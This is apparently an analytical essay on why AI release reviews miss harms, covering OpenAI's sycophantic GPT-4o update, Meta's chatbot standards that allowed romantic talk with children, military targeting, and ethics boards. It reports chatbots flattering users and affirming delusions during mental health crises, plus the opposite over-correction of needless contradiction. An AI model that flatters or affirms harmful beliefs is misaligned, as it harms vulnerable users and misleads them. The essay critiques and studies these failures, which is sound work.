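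If OpenAI's version is right, the reviewers noticed a symptom but did not identify the harm. If the employees are right, the reviewers did identify it, but managers gave more weight to the usage figures. In that case, the review failed more because reviewers lacked authority than because they lacked knowledge. The employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, but OpenAI could easily settle the point with the Slack channel's creation date. In both accounts, people with relevant experience had doubts, and OpenAI launched anyway because of the good results from users.

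The problem was foreseeable. OpenAI's own specification for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of its release process.

### The rollback and the new rules

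Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced.

That version, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with GG.

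The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain most of these cases, since it was available for only a few days and the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. We also can't tell from the cases how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But they do show that the danger extended well beyond praise for bad business ideas, and that a review of one update was too narrow to catch a problem that had built up over several.

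On 2 May OpenAI changed its release rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models earlier, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

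These rules address the missing test and give testers' doubts more weight. But they don't specify who decides whether a doubt is serious enough, or set a score that a model must reach. A manager who wanted to launch could still consider the testers' objections and reject them. Managers also still had an incentive to do so. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

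### Whether the fix worked

The next major model, GPT-5, became ChatGPT's default in August 2025. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* claims that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25 percent less often than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the models for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for families, also found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

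But OpenAI was still building better tests for mental distress when it launched GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). When it had new tests, it used them to compare the August version of the model with an update from October. The addendum gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
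| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, so they don't show that GPT-5 mishandled three-quarters of all conversations about mental health. The improvement may also look larger than it was, because OpenAI developed the update and the tests at the same time. Still, three months after promising to take such problems seriously, the company released a major model without these tests, on which the model would have done badly.

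For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), independent researchers Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 showed a third as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-4o, with stronger instances counting for more. However, GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

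The same study shows that testing a model outside its product can be misleading. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for programmers, because they can automate it. Kirgis and colleagues also had assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, and in ChatGPT it referred people to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though by a smaller margin, so reviewers cannot adjust API results by a fixed amount. The behaviour of one API model also reversed within two months, although its name had not changed.

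The study is small, with 14 scenarios for each version, and the human graders agreed with each other only moderately. It used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next, which was sensible for a controlled comparison but left out the effect of memory. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, so even a test of the real interface may not cover the product as a regular user experiences it.

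More recent studies suggest that sycophancy is still a problem across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that every model it tested tends to agree with and flatter people, with no significant trend since 2024. In the same study, even chatbots designed to be more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices, so flattery may do less damage to everyday decisions than to people in a crisis. Newer models are not always less sycophantic than the ones they replace. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score in Google's Gemini series rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

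*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models in September 2026, with and without an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all of them but also made them more likely to fail in the opposite direction, which the paper calls the "paternalism trap".

| Model | Sycophancy, normal | Sycophancy, with instruction | Opposite failure, normal | Opposite failure, with instruction |
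|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

Most of the remaining sycophancy was mild, but about half of the new failures were severe. A company that blocked releases based only on a sycophancy score would encourage its engineers to build a model that contradicts people who deserve support. The release standard needs to limit both kinds of failure, as China's standard for chatbots does with forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals.

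### Meta's approved standards

Unlike OpenAI, which had no release test for the harm, Meta had written rules about how its chatbots should talk to children, but the rules were bad. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, though it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

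According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Busy approvers may have missed a few examples in such a long document. If so, several approvals gave no more protection than one careful reader would have, because each department could assume another had checked the sections on children.

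Court filings from New Mexico suggest that Meta's safety staff understood the danger. In January 2024 the company's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18, and its global head of safety agreed that staff should try to stop this, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Two months later, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the managers responsible for generative AI had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

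Meta says the state selected documents to give a false impression. None of the cited messages is by Zuckerberg, and some report that he wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with characters under 18. The filings are weak evidence about his motives. They are better evidence that the child-safety specialists could object to a decision but not block it. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version.

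Meta's standards already covered child safety, so adding it to a list of risks would not have solved this problem. Meta needed to give authority over that part of the document to the people who understood the harm. It also needed someone outside the product team to read the specific examples, which were the standard in practice because contractors used them to judge answers.

### Biological weapons and military targeting

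Some critics think governments and companies have made a much larger mistake of this kind. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about dangerous AI has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and has hidden how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that governments proposed compute thresholds and controls on model weights because they feared that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. In 2024 almost no existing model was above the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so those rules did not cover the models that armies were using. They add that smaller models can also be dangerous if someone adapts them to a military task. Israel had used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy in Gaza, and Khlaaf and colleagues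 say these systems contributed to a large civilian death toll. Although these were not general-purpose models, defence contractors had begun to promote general-purpose models for similar work, including automatic targeting reports.

Khlaaf and colleagues are especially worried about personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about ordinary people, which attackers can sometimes extract by asking the right questions. An enemy could use that information to find and profile people. Attackers might also plant false material in public training data, and a military that used the resulting model would have the same weakness. The paper therefore recommends keeping personal data out of training, recording the origin of every component, and considering separate models for military use.

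A model can pass every test for biological weapons and still help an army choose the wrong targets. The proposed remedy, removing personal information from the training data, would protect against some leaks but would not prevent this use, because a targeting system gets much of its information when an officer uses it. An army that has intercepted millions of phone calls can give them to a model that learned nothing about the callers in training.

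It is also unclear how far attention to biological weapons caused the neglect of targeting. The EU exempts military systems and the Pentagon exempts most decision-support tools for other reasons, and both exemptions would probably exist if nobody had ever tested a model on virology. A weaker claim is more plausible: lawmakers have limited time, and a company that advertises its weapons tests can give them the impression that someone has dealt with military danger in general.

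One reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that biological weapons and military targeting need different reviews. A developer can test each version of a model once for biological weapons risk and apply safeguards to everyone. A review of targeting has to cover a particular army's data, its rules of engagement and how much time its officers have to check each proposal. The developer usually can't see any of this, and a refusal classifier doesn't help when the customer has a contract for the work.

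This reply is correct, but it does not answer their main complaint. It explains why a company's biology team should not review air strikes, but someone else would still have to. None of this is a reason to drop the biology tests. Khlaaf and colleagues call the weapons danger hypothetical, and there is no public record of an attack that depended on a chatbot, but reviewers test for such weapons because they want to act before the first attack.

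### How much an untested harm matters

A simple calculation shows when a new test is better than an improved old one. The figures are invented. Out of every 100 systems, 2 would help someone build a biological weapon, 1 would help with a serious cyberattack, and 3 would do a harm for which there is no test. No system has more than one of these dangers. If *pᵢ* is the number of systems with danger *i* and *dᵢ* is the share that the tests detect, the number of dangerous systems that reviewers approve is

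*R* = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)

| Tests | Biological | Cyber | Third harm | Dangerous systems approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests that detect 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Two tests that detect 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.03 |
| Two tests that detect 90%, and one for the third harm that detects 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Improving the existing tests for the first two harms eliminates nine-tenths of their errors, but reduces the total number of dangerous systems missed by only 8 percent. Adding a test for the third harm that catches only half of the systems that could cause it reduces the total by 45 percent. Without a test for the third harm, even perfect tests for the first two would miss 3 dangerous systems in every 100.

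The calculation treats all the harms as equally bad, which a defender of short lists would dispute. Per 100 systems, the better old tests prevent 0.27 disasters, while the new test prevents 1.5 cases of the third harm. The new test is the better choice unless the two listed dangers are more than about 5.6 times (1.5/0.27) as bad as the third harm. An engineered epidemic could easily be thousands of times as bad as a flattering chatbot if each counts as one event, but the comparison should include everyone the faulty product affects. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. One careless update can reach that many vulnerable people, though the figure is not evidence that ChatGPT made any of them ill.

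Improving a good test from 90 to 99 percent is also usually much more work than building a crude test where none exists. OpenAI could have started with a few hundred questions in which the user was plainly wrong.

### Research ethics boards and Stanford's alternative

A review may omit a harm because its rules require it to. Under federal rules, US research ethics boards weigh the risks to participants but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

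Suppose a university team wants to train a system to recognise people by the way they walk, using videos of volunteers. The ethics board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and how the team would store the videos. If the answers were good, it would approve the study. It would not consider whether a police state might use the system to follow protesters, even if that were the most serious danger in the project.

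The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Research on prisons, drugs or immigration can change public policy, and a board that could reject a study because it disliked the likely policy could suppress inconvenient facts. Board members who know about medical consent also may not be good at predicting how governments will use a technology. But if no other body looks at these effects, a researcher can truthfully say that the project passed an ethics review, and outsiders may think the review covered much more than it did.

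Stanford University addressed this gap by adding a second review, the Ethics and Society Review, for proposals to a university funding programme for AI research. Applicants describe how their work might harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel from several disciplines responds. Researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

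In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. These results counter the common objection that researchers would find a broader review intolerable, but they are weaker evidence about whether the review prevents harm. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to speak well of the panel, and a change in design may be large or trivial. Comparing similar projects with and without the review several years later would be more informative.

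Sahoo and colleagues warn of "ethics laundering", treating the paperwork as a substitute for changing decisions. Stanford's process guards against this better than a voluntary statement because funding depends on it. It also happens early, when a team can still choose different data or drop a feature. A company could copy this by requiring a short account of possible harms before it funds a new product, long before anyone has committed to a launch date. The method would work less well for a model like GPT-4o, whose uses change after release. OpenAI says that a year before the April update, people used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice.

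### How broad a mandate should be

These cases seem to favour letting reviewers consider any harm. A fixed list of risks would probably not have included sycophancy in early 2025, while a curious tester with a general mandate might have stopped the update. There are three serious objections to giving reviewers such a broad mandate.

A broad mandate, such as a rule against "harm to society", is too vague for a developer to prepare for, unlike a test with a known threshold. Sahoo and colleagues want narrow triggers that an institution sets in advance, yet one of their examples is "credible military integration", which could cover both a targeting system and a program that translates army menus. Vague rules can be too lenient as well as too strict, because a committee that wants to approve a product can always find that its benefits to society outweigh its harms.

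Each additional test also produces false alarms. Suppose that every test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe systems and that the errors are independent. With ten tests, the chance that a safe system gets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If a review runs thirty independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless product, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent. Staff would spend most of their time investigating harmless products, and might start to dismiss alarms without checking them. This is a good argument against letting every test block a release automatically.

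The most serious objection to a broad mandate is that a government could use it to censor chatbots, as China does, or to punish a company it dislikes. Company committees threaten free speech less because users can switch to a competitor, but a manager could still use a vague rule to block a rival team's product.

The objections are strongest against a power to block a model indefinitely. They are much weaker against a short delay. For another invented example, let *B* be the benefit of a good update and suppose that a sycophantic one would do four times as much harm, or 4*B*. Under the release rule used earlier, OpenAI should cancel the update only if the probability of sycophancy is above *B*/(*B* + 4*B*), or 20 percent. A week's delay might cost only a fiftieth of the benefit. If a week of extra tests would reveal a real problem half of the time, the delay is worthwhile when the probability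 *p* satisfies

*p* × 0.5 × 4*B* > *B*/50

which means any probability above 1 percent. The unease of several experienced testers would easily meet that standard, even if it came nowhere near 20 percent.

Reviewers could have a broad power to delay a release and a narrower power to refuse it. To delay it, they would name the harm, the people it might affect and the test they planned to run. To refuse it, they would need a published standard or evidence from that test. The delay should end automatically unless the test finds something. Otherwise, reviewers could keep renewing it without new evidence and block a product over a harm they thought only 1 percent likely.
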